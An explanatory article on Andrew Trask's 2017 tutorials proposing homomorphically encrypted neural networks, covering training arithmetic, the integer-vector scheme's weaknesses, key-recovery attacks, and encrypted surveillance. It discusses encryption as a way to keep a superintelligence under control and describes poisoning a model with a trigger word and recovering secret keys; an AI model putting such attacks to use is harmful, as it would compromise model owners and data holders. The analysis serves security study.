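# Andrew Trask's 2017 tutorials on encrypted deep learning and the idea of homomorphically encrypted AI

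## What Andrew Trask proposed in 2017

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted numbers without reading them, and the result is encrypted too. In March 2017 Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher with a blog on deep learning, proposed using it to encrypt a neural network itself, whereas earlier work had mostly encrypted the data that go into the network. He trained the encrypted network on ordinary readable data, and only one person held the key needed to read its output. He thought this would stop people from stealing valuable models and might also keep a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, under human control.

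Trask made the proposal in a tutorial with code, *Building Safe A.I.*, which he published on 17 March under his online name, iamtrask (2017). At least one blogger noticed the second claim and shared the link that month under the heading *A method for "locking up" a computer super intelligence* (2017). Trask published a second tutorial, *Safe crime detection* (2017), on 5 June. It applied the idea to surveillance that would invade only criminals' privacy, with a spam filter as the working example.

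Trask came from industry. He was a founding member of the machine learning lab at Digital Reasoning, a company that analysed text and audio, and he trained a neural network of over 160 billion parameters that his publisher's author page, Manning's *Andrew W. Trask*, calls the world's largest. By October 2018 he was a doctoral student at Oxford and led OpenMined, an open-source project on encrypted and decentralised AI, as he told Bhutani (2018) in *Interview with Deep Learning Researcher and Leader of OpenMined*. OpenMined was already under way in July 2017, when Sun Yin first came across it at an event in Toronto (Sun Yin, 2017, *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects*). In the interview Trask advised beginners to write short posts that teach one subject step by step with toy code, and the March tutorial is a post of that sort.

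### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the counts of words in an email, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to each sum. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces a prediction. The weights hold what the network has learned, so anyone who copies them and knows the design has a working copy of the network.

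A neural network learns by changing its weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the first predictions are too. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the right answer. The difference, called the error signal, determines which way each weight should move and how far.

Take the smallest possible case, with a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the right answer is 1.6. The error is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the prediction was too low. The program now multiplies the error by the input and by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

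0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.6) × 2 = 0.62

The next prediction is 1.24, which is closer. A large network does the same with a great many weights over millions of examples.

iamtrask told readers to remember the error signal above all, because without it a network cannot learn. The arithmetic matters just as much for his purpose. Every step in the example is an addition, a subtraction or a multiplication. An encryption scheme that permits those operations could therefore carry out the training while the weight stayed encrypted from start to finish. The fixed curve is harder, and the tutorial replaces it with an approximation built from additions and multiplications.

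### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

Encryption turns a readable value, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. Trask used a public key and a secret key. The owner can share the public key freely, and anyone who has it can encrypt numbers and compute on the ciphertexts, but only the secret key can decrypt them.

It may seem odd that a sum could survive scrambling, but a toy scheme shows how. Let the secret key be 97. To encrypt a small number, add a random multiple of 97 to it. Then 3 might become 3 + 41 × 97 = 3,980, and 4 might become 4 + 58 × 97 = 5,630. A stranger who knows neither the key nor the messages can still add the two ciphertexts and get 9,610. The key holder divides 9,610 by 97, keeps the remainder, and finds 7. Multiplication works as well: 3,980 × 5,630 = 22,407,400, which leaves a remainder of 12. (The true answer has to stay below 97, and the toy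 has no public key. A real scheme publishes extra material so that strangers can encrypt.)

The toy scheme provides no security, because anyone who learns that 3,980 stands for 3 can subtract 3 to get 3,977 and factor it into 41 × 97. Real schemes prevent this by adding noise, a small random error, to each encryption, so that the subtraction no longer leaves an exact multiple of the key. Trask explained in the tutorial that there must be enough noise to hide the message from everyone else, but little enough that the key holder can round it away.

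Noise grows as the computation proceeds, and past a certain point rounding gives the wrong answer. *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues, 2020), written for readers outside cryptography, gives a small example. Suppose the correct value is the point (1, 1) and the accumulated error is 0.3 in one direction and 0.6 in the other. The key holder then has (1.3, 1.6), rounds to the nearest whole numbers, and gets (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). Nothing in the ciphertext shows that the result is wrong.

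For about thirty years nobody had a way around this. Two inventors of the RSA public-key system and a colleague had raised the idea of fully homomorphic encryption in the late 1970s, partly because RSA came close to it. *Why Theoretical Computer Scientists Aren't Worried About Privacy* (2013) explains that one can multiply RSA ciphertexts but not add them. In 2009 Craig Gentry constructed the first fully homomorphic scheme, which allows any computation of any length. His main technique, bootstrapping, removes noise without revealing the message. The key holder encrypts the old secret key under a new one and publishes the encrypted key. Anyone can then run decryption as a homomorphic computation on a noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key. This produces the same message encrypted under the new key, with only the noise added by running the decryption. One can repeat the step whenever the noise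 runs high.

Gentry's original method was too slow to use, though Bowditch and colleagues treat it as the foundation for later practical software. In 2017, Trask thought most fully homomorphic schemes were still "incredibly slow", so he looked for a faster one that allowed fewer operations and worked on whole numbers rather than single bits. He chose an integer-vector scheme because it was simpler to explain, though he said it was "possibly less secure" and that two others, YASHE and FV, were probably better.

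Trask also pointed out that the idea would work with any scheme that can add and multiply encrypted numbers. A successful attack on the integer-vector scheme would therefore make the tutorial's code insecure, but it would not by itself refute the proposal.

### Encrypting the network instead of the data

Most people who combined neural networks with homomorphic encryption wanted to protect the data. The best-known example came from a group at Microsoft. Dowlin, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, showed how to convert a trained network into one that runs on encrypted inputs. A hospital, for instance, encrypts a patient's record and sends it to a cloud service. The service runs its network on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted prediction, which the hospital decrypts. The service never sees the record or the answer. (Trask cited CryptoNets as a case of training on encrypted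 data. That is not quite right: the network has finished learning before any encrypted data reach it.)

Researchers still work this way. In *Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing*, Nguyen (2025) reported a method for finding faces in encrypted drone images with accuracy within about 1% of the unencrypted benchmark. *Computer Vision over Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, a 2025 tutorial at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, covered the same arrangement.

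Trask instead encrypted the network's weights and left the data unencrypted. Multiplying an unencrypted input by an encrypted weight produces a ciphertext, so the prediction, the error signal and the updated weight are also encrypted. The machine that trains the network holds the data and does all the arithmetic, but its owner cannot tell what the network has learned or even whether it is improving.

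| | Encrypted data (Dowlin and colleagues) | Encrypted network (iamtrask) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret key | The owner of the data | The owner of the network |
| Who can read the data | Only their owner | Whoever trains or runs the network on them |
| Who can read the weights | The service that hosts the network | Only the key holder |
| Who can read the predictions | The owner of the data | Only the key holder |

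Trask's main argument for the reversal was that most commercial uses depend on pooling data from many consumers. To train one model on their encrypted data, a company would need them all to use the same key, which defeats the purpose, since each customer ought to have their own. The trained network would also be useless to anyone without that key.

In Trask's proposal, a company trains a network in the ordinary way for a while, encrypts it, and sends it with a public key to party A, who trains it further on data that stay with A. The company then decrypts the returned network, encrypts it under a different key and sends it to party B. Neither party can read the network or get usable predictions from it, and neither can tell that the other received the same one. Trask concluded that the company keeps control of its intellectual property and each user keeps control of their data.

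The second half of that conclusion is too strong. A keeps the records, but the company decrypts weights trained on them, so it receives some information about them. How much depends on the network and the amount of data. Trask does show that the company never needs to collect the records themselves.

That August, n1analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), inspired by one of Trask's posts, described a simpler version of the arrangement. Alice trains a spam filter with a vocabulary of about 8,000 words on her own emails, encrypts its weights and sends them to Bob. To score each of his emails, Bob's computer starts with an encrypted constant and, for each word, adds the word's encrypted weight multiplied by the number of times the word occurs. Bob sends the encrypted totals to Alice, who decrypts them and classifies an email as spam if its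 total is positive and as genuine if it is negative. The filter's error rate was the same as without encryption.

This shows that combining plain data with encrypted weights need not reduce accuracy, at least for a simple model. But this task was much easier than what Trask attempted in March, because Alice did all her training without encryption, and Bob's computer only had to add ciphertexts and multiply them by numbers it already had. Training a multilayer network under encryption also requires multiplying ciphertexts by one another, since the error signal has to pass back through encrypted weights.

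### The two promises

Trask presented the March tutorial as a response to many people's fear that a powerful AI would one day choose to harm humanity. He cited Stephen Hawking, who, Trask wrote, had just called for a new world government to control what AI could do. Trask wanted a technical answer that would leave an AI free to become clever enough to cure cancer or end world hunger, while a person with a key decided how far anyone could apply what it had learned. He promised only "toy-ish example code". One network in the post learned a small logic function, and the other learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

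Trask made two promises for the method, one of which was protection against theft. If the weights stay encrypted throughout, a company can train a valuable model on machines it does not trust, or send it to customers, and nobody who copies the files will get a working model. Cryptographers can test this as they test other claims about secrecy, by giving an attacker the encrypted weights, the public key and anything else a real deployment would expose, then seeing whether the attacker can recover the model or build one as good. The principle hardly depends on the size of the network, so tests on a toy network can provide real evidence.

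Trask also presented encryption as a way to control an AI. An encrypted network can make only encrypted predictions, however intelligent it becomes. Trask presumed that these predictions would have no effect on the world, because nobody could understand them without the secret key. He added that the whole outside world would also be encrypted from the AI's point of view. The person with the key could release the AI by decrypting its weights, or decrypt its predictions one at a time, which he said "seems safer".

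A scheme could fully fulfill the first promise and still leave the second in doubt. A cure for cancer is useless while it stays encrypted, so someone has to decrypt it, and the prediction can then affect the world like any other advice. Safety then depends on what the key holder chooses to read, whether they can judge it, and what they do next. Neither the strength of the encryption nor the film-review network has any bearing on this. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, raised similar objections in the thread *Building Safe A.I*. One of them, however, thought Trask had never meant to solve the control problem and only wanted to keep bad actors from tampering with an AI before it grew powerful.

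## How to train a network with encrypted weights

Both promises depend on a network being able to learn while its weights stay encrypted. Trask showed one way to do this in Python. He took a scheme that can add and multiply encrypted whole numbers, then rewrote each of the network's computations to use only those two operations.

### The encryption scheme

For simplicity, iamtrask chose the integer-vector scheme over YASHE, which handles decimals well and which Dowlin and colleagues had used for CryptoNets. Zhou and Wornell, in *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications*, had designed the integer-vector scheme to perform a few operations quickly. Most homomorphic schemes of the time encrypted one bit per ciphertext, so even simple arithmetic required long series of bit operations. Computing x₂² − 4x₁x₃ on 8-bit numbers that way took more than 300 additions and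 300 multiplications. The integer-vector scheme does it in one operation on an encrypted vector, or list of numbers.

The scheme turns a message x, a vector of whole numbers, into a slightly longer vector c, the ciphertext, so that

Sc = wx + e

S is the secret key and e is the noise. The fixed number w makes the message large compared with the noise. The key holder decrypts by computing Sc, dividing by w and rounding to the nearest whole number.

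Suppose w is 16, the message is 5, the key is (1, 7) and the ciphertext is (27, 8). The key holder multiplies matching entries and adds the results to get 1 × 27 + 7 × 8 = 83. That is 16 × 5 plus noise of 3. Dividing 83 by 16 gives 5.19, which rounds to 5.

Adding ciphertexts adds the messages, but it adds the noise too. Take four ciphertexts that each hold the message 2 with a noise of 3. Each comes to 16 × 2 + 3 = 35 under the key, so their sum comes to 140. Dividing by 16 gives 8.75, which rounds to 9, although the right answer is 8. The total noise is now 12, and rounding only works while the noise stays below w/2, which here is 8. A larger w leaves more room, though iamtrask warned that too large a value can corrupt the data. (His decryption function drops the fraction where his formula rounds, so it would actually return 8 in this case.)

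Zhou and Wornell did all this arithmetic modulo a large number q, which means that they discarded multiples of q. Their full equation is Sc = qk + wx + e, where k is a vector of whole numbers. The tutorial's code leaves q out, which makes some later steps easier, but the argument that the scheme is secure depends on q.

### Key switching and the public key

So far only the key holder can encrypt, because making a suitable c requires knowing S. The tutorial creates a public key using key switching, which turns a ciphertext under one secret key into a ciphertext of the same message under another.

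The encryption scheme treats an unencrypted message as a ciphertext whose key leaves it unchanged. This key is 1 for a single number and the identity matrix for a vector. Switching from this key to a random secret one encrypts the message. Anyone who has the means to make this switch can therefore encrypt messages, but it doesn't help them decrypt.

In the example above, the owner's secret key is (1, 7), and the owner publishes one pair of numbers for each power of two. The pair for 64 is (44, 3), because 44 + 7 × 3 = 65, which is 64 plus a noise of 1. The pair for 16 is (−17, 5), because −17 + 7 × 5 = 18, which is 16 plus a noise of 2. A sender can encrypt 5 without knowing the secret key. The sender multiplies 5 by w to get 80, writes 80 as 64 + 16, and adds the two pairs to get (27, 8), the ciphertext used earlier.

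Splitting 80 into powers of two keeps the noise down. If the owner published only an encryption of 1, the sender would have to multiply it by 80, which would also multiply its noise by 80. With a pair for each binary digit, each pair's noise is added at most once.

The pairs, placed side by side, form the matrix M, which is the public key. In Zhou and Wornell's notation, the upper part of M is S\* − TA + E and the lower part is A. For encryption, S\* holds the powers of two, T is the secret (here 7), A is a set of random numbers and E is the noise. The sender multiplies M by the binary digits of wx.

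Only the noise keeps T secret. Without it, the pair for 64 would be (43, 3), and anybody could solve 43 + 3T = 64 to find that T is 7. With noise, an attacker has many equations that are all slightly wrong. Zhou and Wornell rely on the assumption that solving such systems, a problem known as learning with errors, is hard when the numbers are large. The key-switching function printed in the tutorial adds no noise. It draws E by taking random fractions below 1 and dropping the fractional part, so every entry of E is zero, and one division recovers each entry of the secret from the public key.

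Key switching is also used after other operations. Multiplying two ciphertexts of length n produces one of length n² under a larger key, and switching keys brings the length back to n. Multiplying an encrypted vector by a matrix leaves the ciphertext unchanged but changes its key, and a switch restores the usual key. Making a switching matrix requires the secret key, so the owner has to prepare one for every kind of operation the trainer will need and send them all with the network.

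### Decimals and curves

A network's weights are decimals, often small ones, but the scheme encrypts only whole numbers. Trask therefore multiplied everything by 1,000, so 0.2 became 200 and 0.5 became 500. Their product is then 100,000, which has to be divided by 1,000 twice to get back to 0.1. The first division returns the product to the same scale as the other numbers, where 100 stands for 0.1, and the second turns it back into a decimal.

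Without the first division, every multiplication would add another factor of 1,000, so the fifth power of a number would carry a factor of 10¹⁵. The tutorial's code can divide the ciphertext directly by the scaling factor because it has no modulus q. In modular arithmetic, division by 1,000 leaves remainders that rounding no longer removes, and Dahl (2017) needed a separate protocol to remove them in *Private Deep Learning with MPC*.

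The scaling factor also limits precision. In *Blockchain as a Service*, Mendis, Wu and colleagues (2018) used the integer-vector scheme to encrypt the first layer of trained networks. When they scaled the weights by 128, accuracy was comparable to that of the unencrypted networks. Scaling by 32 gave a worse result because rounding to whole numbers lost too much precision.

The fixed function that a network applies to its sums was harder to deal with. Trask's networks use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The e in this formula is the constant 2.718..., unrelated to the noise.) It needs an exponential and a division, which the scheme doesn't offer. The tutorial replaces it with the first terms of its Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a curve by powers of x:

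1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

Powers are repeated multiplications, so the scheme can compute the formula. At x = 1 it gives 0.7313, close to the true value of 0.7311. At x = 3 it gives 1.19, but the true value is 0.953. A sigmoid should never go above 1, and an output that does causes more trouble in training than a small error would.

Training needs the slope of the curve as well as its height, and networks like these compute the slope as the output times one minus the output. An output of 1.19 gives a slope of about −0.23, although the slope of a real sigmoid is always positive. The negative slope reverses the correction, so a prediction that is already too high gets pushed higher, and the next one is further out of range.

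### One training step on ciphertexts

The tutorial's larger network predicts whether film reviews are favourable. It has eight hidden units, which are intermediate sums between the words and the prediction. Each word in the vocabulary has eight weights, which Trask's code encrypts together as one vector. The code also encrypts the eight weights that connect the hidden units to the prediction as a single vector.

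For each review, the program adds up the encrypted vectors of the words that occur in it and divides by the number of words. This step takes little computation because the trainer can read the review, so the program can select the right vectors without multiplying any ciphertexts.

Next the program computes an inner product of two ciphertexts: it multiplies each of the eight encrypted sums by its encrypted output weight and adds the products. It then scales the result down and applies the polynomial to get an encrypted prediction.

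The correct answer is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, so the program subtracts an encryption of 1 from the prediction if the review is favourable and otherwise leaves the prediction as it is. The result is the error, which is still encrypted. To correct the output weights, the program multiplies the error by the eight hidden sums and by a step size of 0.1. It also passes the error back through the output weights to find the correction for the words, and subtracts that correction from the vector of every word in the review before going on to the next one.

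Most of the computing time goes to multiplying ciphertexts by one another. According to Zhou and Wornell, the time for an inner product grows with the cube of the ciphertext's length, so doubling the length makes it take eight times as long. The time for an addition or a multiplication by a matrix grows only with the square. Inner products also add noise much faster, so Zhou and Wornell advised using as few as possible, especially in sequence. The sigmoid polynomial alone needs three in a row, because each can at most double the highest power of x and the polynomial goes up to the fifth power.

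Some operations that are simple on ordinary numbers are awkward on encrypted ones. Trask found it "surprisingly inefficient" to multiply two encrypted vectors entry by entry, because the scheme can only do it through a matrix multiplication or a series of inner products. The weight update multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another, and the code has to do this with inner products too.

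### The film reviews

The network processed about two reviews a second. The printed log stops after 1,042 reviews (4.33% of the training set), with 788 correct (75.6%). This implies a training set of about 24,000 reviews, so one full pass would take over three hours. The log has no score on reviews set aside for testing, although the code includes a function to compute one.

The 75.6% is a running average over the whole log, so it includes early predictions made when the network had learned almost nothing. The average was 65.3% after 101 reviews. Between the 501st and the 1,001st, the network got 403 out of 500 right, or about 81%, while guessing would get about half right. The program made each prediction before it updated the weights on that review, so these predictions are better evidence of learning than scores on reviews the network had already trained on.

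Encryption covered less of the work than the demonstration might suggest. Before training, the program counts how often each word occurs in favourable and unfavourable reviews, and discards common words that appear at similar rates in both. This step uses the unencrypted text and labels, and it makes the network's task easier. The proposal allows this, but some of the information the system uses about the reviews was never encrypted.

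The program also uses the secret key throughout training. According to a comment in iamtrask's code, it decrypts predictions "on the fly" so that people can watch. It also uses the decrypted predictions to calculate accuracy. A favourable review counts as correct if its prediction is at or above the average of all predictions so far, and an unfavourable one if it is below. None of these decrypted numbers go back into the weights, so the learning itself could run without the key, but party A would then be unable to tell 81% accuracy from 50% and would not notice if training went wrong.

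### When the numbers run out of range

The tutorial's smaller demonstration shows how easily training can go wrong. The network must learn XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network without a hidden layer cannot learn this function; when Dahl tried, the predictions all stayed at 0.5. The usual remedy is to add a hidden layer, which has four units in this case. With two inputs, a third that is always on, and one output, the network has 16 weights.

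Dahl rebuilt the network a month after the tutorial came out. He replaced homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, which splits each number into random parts and distributes them among several computers so that no computer can read the number alone. He kept Trask's network and polynomial. Within 100 rounds of training, the error jumped from about 0.5 to more than 10²². The sums inside the network had left the range where the polynomial resembles a sigmoid, and Dahl noted that this would exceed the limits of any finite number format, even with unprotected numbers.

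Adding Taylor series terms up to the ninth power helped only a little and made the eventual collapse more sudden. Stopping at the third power let training run for 500 rounds, but the predictions were poor. Replacing the Taylor series with a polynomial fitted to the sigmoid over the whole interval from −10 to 10 worked. The new polynomial is less accurate near zero but far more accurate over the rest of the interval.

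| x | True sigmoid | Taylor polynomial (iamtrask) | Fitted polynomial (Dahl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.19 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5.66 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 190.5 | 1.05 |

With the fitted polynomial, training ran for 10,000 rounds without a collapse, and the network got seven of the eight possible inputs right. Dahl wasn't sure how Trask had avoided the problem, but the best guess was a combination of small starting weights, a small step size and fewer than about 300 rounds. If that is right, the XOR network learned because Trask stopped training in time, and a trainer who can't read the error will find it hard to know when to stop.

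Researchers still struggle with the range problem. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) studies networks that run on encrypted data under CKKS, now the standard scheme for this. CKKS works on approximate decimals. After each multiplication it divides out the extra scaling factor and reduces the modulus at the same time, which avoids the remainders that caused Dahl trouble. It still can't compute a sigmoid directly, so engineers still use polynomials. They usually set the polynomial's range by running sample data through the network and taking the largest and smallest sums, sometimes adding a margin.

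That is unsafe. Kern and colleagues took a network for recognising handwritten digits, whose ranges had been sampled from the standard MNIST collection, and ran it on digits from another collection. Even without tampering, 5.18% of the images pushed some sum out of range. For a larger network that classifies photographs, they searched for small rotations and slight noise that would cause an overflow, and found them for 46.7% of images. An overflow makes the output garbage, and nobody can detect this until the key holder decrypts it.

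Kern and colleagues use a verification program to prove limits that each sum in the network can never exceed for any permitted input. The designers then fit a separate polynomial to each sum within its limits. The limits for the next layer account for the small errors of each polynomial. No overflow occurred in any of their tests, and their proof rules out overflows for all permitted inputs. The photograph network's accuracy fell slightly, from 77.28% to 75.13%, with polynomials of degree up to 247. They expect the limits to become too loose to be useful in much deeper networks unless the method is extended.

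Trask's trainer could not use this method as it stands, because the verification program computes the limits from fixed weights that it can read. In encrypted training, the weights change with every example, and only the key holder can read them. The key holder could decrypt the network from time to time, check the ranges and fit new polynomials. Under Trask's plan, the company gets the network back after each party trains it, so it could do this then, but it would not notice a collapse during a party's training until it got the network back.

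## Whether an encrypted model stays secret when others use it

In Trask's plan, party A trains the company's network and is also in the best position to steal it. A holds the encrypted weights, the public key and the key-switching matrices, and can keep copies after returning the network. If A can work out the secret key from these, A can decrypt the model. Encrypting the network under a new key for party B doesn't help, because B receives the same kind of material for the new key.

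The plan's benefit to consumers also depends on the model staying secret. iamtrask hoped that people would keep their data at home and "opt in" to models that train on their lives. He thought companies would have less of an excuse for collecting the data once their models were safe from theft. Companies that still fear theft could keep using that excuse to collect the data.

### What the published code gives away

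Because the tutorial's key-switching function adds no noise, anyone with the public key can compute the secret key. Each column of the public matrix contains a random number, and above it a known number minus the product of the secret and the random number. The secret has several entries, but they all share the same random number within a column, so one column reveals them all. (About one random number in ten is 0, which reveals nothing, and the attacker moves on to the next column.)

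Restoring a little noise would not be enough to hide the secret. In the earlier example, the column for 64 was (44, 3), with a secret of 7 and noise of 1. An attacker who ignores the noise computes (64 − 44)/3 = 6.67 and rounds it to 7. The code also draws each entry of the secret from the digits 0 to 9, so an attacker could try all ten.

Zhou and Wornell's design does better because it works modulo a large number q, a step the tutorial leaves out. Suppose q is only 101, the known number is 4, the secret is 58 and the random number is 37. The secret times the random number is 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 101. Without noise, the column therefore shows 4 − 25 = −21, or 80 modulo 101. The attacker looks for the number that gives 25 when multiplied by 37 modulo 101, and finds 58. With a noise of 1, the column shows 81 and the same calculation gives 88, which is too far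 from 58 for rounding to correct.

An attacker could still try all 101 possible secrets and keep the one that leaves only small errors in every column. Zhou and Wornell therefore put many secret numbers into each equation. Their proposed sizes give 128 per equation and a q of about 2⁵⁰, while the tutorial has one secret digit per equation. All these faults are in a teaching program, and a careful programmer could have fixed them without changing the scheme.

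### Attacks on the scheme itself

Even a correct program would have had weaknesses. Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay had published three attacks on the design in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* in 2016. Each attack requires something beyond the encrypted weights and the public key, so the risk depends on whether Trask's plan would give an attacker that as well.

The most damaging attack recovers the whole secret key, but it needs someone who will decrypt whatever the attacker sends. In the earlier example, the key is (1, 7) and w, the number that scales up the message, is 16. The attacker sends the ciphertext (0, 16). The key holder computes 1 × 0 + 7 × 16 = 112, divides by 16 and returns 7, which is the secret part of the key. At the sizes Zhou and Wornell proposed, 128 such requests reveal the whole key. Bogos and colleagues ran this attack at those sizes and recovered the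 key.

Party A could put ciphertexts like this into the network it returns, and the company would decrypt them along with the real weights. But A learns nothing unless it sees the results, and under Trask's plan the company keeps those private. A company that sells readable predictions is much more exposed, because it decrypts ciphertexts that its customers' machines produced and tells them the results.

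Another attack recovers a message sent to many people under different keys. The scheme encrypts by multiplying the public matrix by the binary digits of the message and adds no randomness at that step, so each new ciphertext gives an eavesdropper more equations about the same digits. At the proposed sizes, a little over 25 recipients provide enough equations to solve for the digits by ordinary elimination, without a secret key. Bogos and colleagues give the example of a service provider that sends one activation key to all its customers.

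Trask's plan mostly avoids this, because A's training changes the weights before the company sends them to B. If the company instead sent the same starting network to thirty parties at once, with each copy encrypted under a different key, anyone who collected all thirty copies could read it.

The remaining attack recovers a secret number from the way binary addition carries digits. Adding 1 to 6 (110 in binary) carries nothing, but adding 1 to 7 (111) carries through every digit. Encrypting a sum directly produces a different ciphertext from adding the separate ciphertexts. Both decrypt to the same number, but the difference between them depends on the carries. An attacker who can obtain direct encryptions of the sums of the secret and various chosen amounts can look up these differences in a prepared table and work out the secret bit by bit.

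It's hard to see why a company would provide such encryptions on purpose, but it might do so by accident. Party A could add a chosen amount to an encrypted weight and return the network. If the company decrypted it, encrypted it again under the same key and sent it back for another round, A would have the encryptions it needed. Changing the key each round prevents this. Trask proposed a different key for B, but to control the network, not to defend against this attack.

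Bogos and colleagues concluded that the scheme's security analysis was incomplete and that encrypting integer vectors needed another approach. That is a good reason not to use the scheme for a valuable model, though Trask's proposal does not depend on this particular scheme.

### Tampering without reading

Better encryption would not stop party A from changing the network. A homomorphic scheme has to let people without the secret key alter ciphertexts in meaningful ways, since otherwise they could not compute with them. In the same example, the ciphertext (27, 8) holds the message 5. Flipping both signs gives (−27, −8), which comes to −83 under the key and decrypts to −5. If A did this to all the output weights of the film-review network, favourable reviews would come out as unfavourable and vice versa.

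The company would notice that as soon as it decrypted the network and tested it. A could sabotage the network more subtly through the training data, which A chooses. It could include many reviews that contain some obscure word and label them all favourable. The network might then classify any review with that word as favourable and behave normally otherwise, so a test on ordinary reviews would probably miss the problem. To rule this out, the company would need a way to check what A trained on, but the arrangement is meant to keep A's data with A.

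Homomorphic encryption can stop bad actors from reading an AI, and so from making precise changes to what it has learned, but they can still damage it. The LessWrong reader who thought Trask's method was meant to prevent tampering was therefore crediting it with a protection that homomorphic encryption doesn't provide.

### What users learn from the answers

The ability to alter ciphertexts also limits what any homomorphic scheme can keep secret from someone who gets decrypted answers. Suppose a company refuses to decrypt one particular weight. An attacker can add an encryption of 1 to it, ask the company to decrypt the result as if it were a prediction, and subtract 1 to get the weight.

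A customer can copy a simple model even if the company decrypts only genuine predictions. For example, n1analytics built a spam filter that scores each email by adding up the weights of its words and a constant. A customer who could see the scores would learn the constant by submitting an empty email, and could then learn each word's weight by submitting an email containing only that word. The filter has 7,994 weights, so the customer could copy it exactly with 7,995 emails, without attacking the encryption. A network with hidden layers is harder to copy exactly, but a customer can still use its answers to train a rival model.

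In the n1analytics arrangement, Bob cannot do this because only Alice sees the scores. One stated aim was to keep Bob from learning which of his own emails are spam. This protects the filter from Bob but also makes it useless to him. Encrypting the model works best when, as in surveillance, its owner wants the answers and the person whose data it processes doesn't need them.

### A detector for crime

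In the June tutorial, Trask proposed that a government send out an encrypted network to detect criminal activity, so the government would no longer need to collect and analyse everyone's data. He used spam as a stand-in for evidence of a crime.

A linear score shows how such a detector can work. Suppose it has a weight of 3 for one word and −2 for another, and a message contains the first word twice and the second once. The score is 3 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 4, and a positive score raises an alarm. The person's device can compute this as Bob's computer did, using Paillier encryption, which allows adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by known numbers. Paillier encryption does not allow multiplying two encrypted numbers together, but this score doesn't require that.

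The same score can be computed with a toy version of Paillier. The key holder picks two secret primes, 3 and 5, and publishes their product, 15. To encrypt a number m, one picks a random number r, computes (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵ and keeps the remainder after division by 15² = 225. With r = 2, the weight 3 encrypts to 53. The weight −2 is treated as 13 modulo 15, and with r = 4 it encrypts to 79.

Multiplying Paillier ciphertexts adds their messages. The device therefore uses the first ciphertext twice and the second once:

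53 × 53 × 79 = 221,911, which leaves 61 after division by 225

The key holder raises 61 to the power of 4, an exponent that comes from the secret primes, and gets a remainder of 16. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 1, and multiplying by 4 to undo the exponent gives 4, the correct score. A real key uses primes so large that nobody can recover them from their product. n1analytics used a product of 1,024 bits, which is short by today's standards, and trained its filter on only 500 emails from the energy company Enron.

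Bowditch and colleagues took the idea closer to real surveillance in 2020. They imagined an agency called Big Brother that wants to find messages supporting the terrorist group ISIS. The agency trains a model on about 37,000 messages, encrypts it and installs it on everyone's devices. When a citizen called Winston sends a message, his device computes an encrypted score and sends it to the agency. The agency decrypts the score and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. Applying the sigmoid after decryption lets the agency use the true function and avoid Dahl's trouble with polynomials. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the agency can ask for a warrant to read Winston's messages.

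The model was 93.0% accurate with 1,000 word features and 95.5% with 7,000. Using 10,000 brought no further gain. Bowditch and colleagues tried both Paillier and FV, one of the schemes Trask had preferred to the integer-vector scheme. FV needed 400 megabytes of memory at the smallest setting they tested and 20 gigabytes at the largest, which is more than most phones have. The larger settings leave more room for noise, but computing a linear score hardly requires it. Paillier has no noise to manage, and they ran it with 44,000 features, compared with 1,000 in most of their FV tests.

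A model that is 95% accurate would still flag many innocent people. Suppose that 100 out of a million messages support ISIS, and that the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of message. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag about 50,000 innocent messages, so nearly everyone who came under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. The agency could raise the threshold, but then it would miss more of the messages it was looking for.

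A more serious objection is that the people under surveillance cannot see what the model detects. Bowditch and colleagues compare the model to an airport metal detector, which also singles out a few people for a search and which nobody can practise on at home. But passengers know that the machine detects metal, whereas Winston cannot tell what his device detects and cannot switch it off. The agency could replace the model with one that detects support for an opposition party, and the new ciphertexts would look as meaningless as the old ones.

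The agency could even use the score to copy the message. Bowditch and colleagues acknowledge that it could add an encrypted function that returns its input. If the score is linear, the agency only needs to choose suitable weights. For example, if three words have weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, and a message contains them 2, 0 and 1 times, the score is 10,002, and the agency can read off all three counts. A single score under a 1,024-bit Paillier key can hold about 150 such counts. Bowditch and colleagues assume that regulations, and the agency's distrust of its own employees, would keep it from wanting the messages.

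The argument depends largely on that assumption. If people could trust the agency that far, they would have less need for encryption. An outside auditor might help. The agency could give the auditor the weights and the random numbers it used to encrypt them, and the auditor could repeat the encryption and check that the result matched the files on people's devices. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but the model could stay hidden from criminals.

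Criminals could also evade detection by faking their scores. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, so someone who controlled their own device could replace the real score with an encryption of −100. The agency would decrypt it and conclude that the message was harmless. Bowditch and colleagues stipulate that Winston cannot disable the feature, but the encryption does not enforce that.

### The cost of training

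Scoring a message is cheap compared with party A's task of training a network under encryption.

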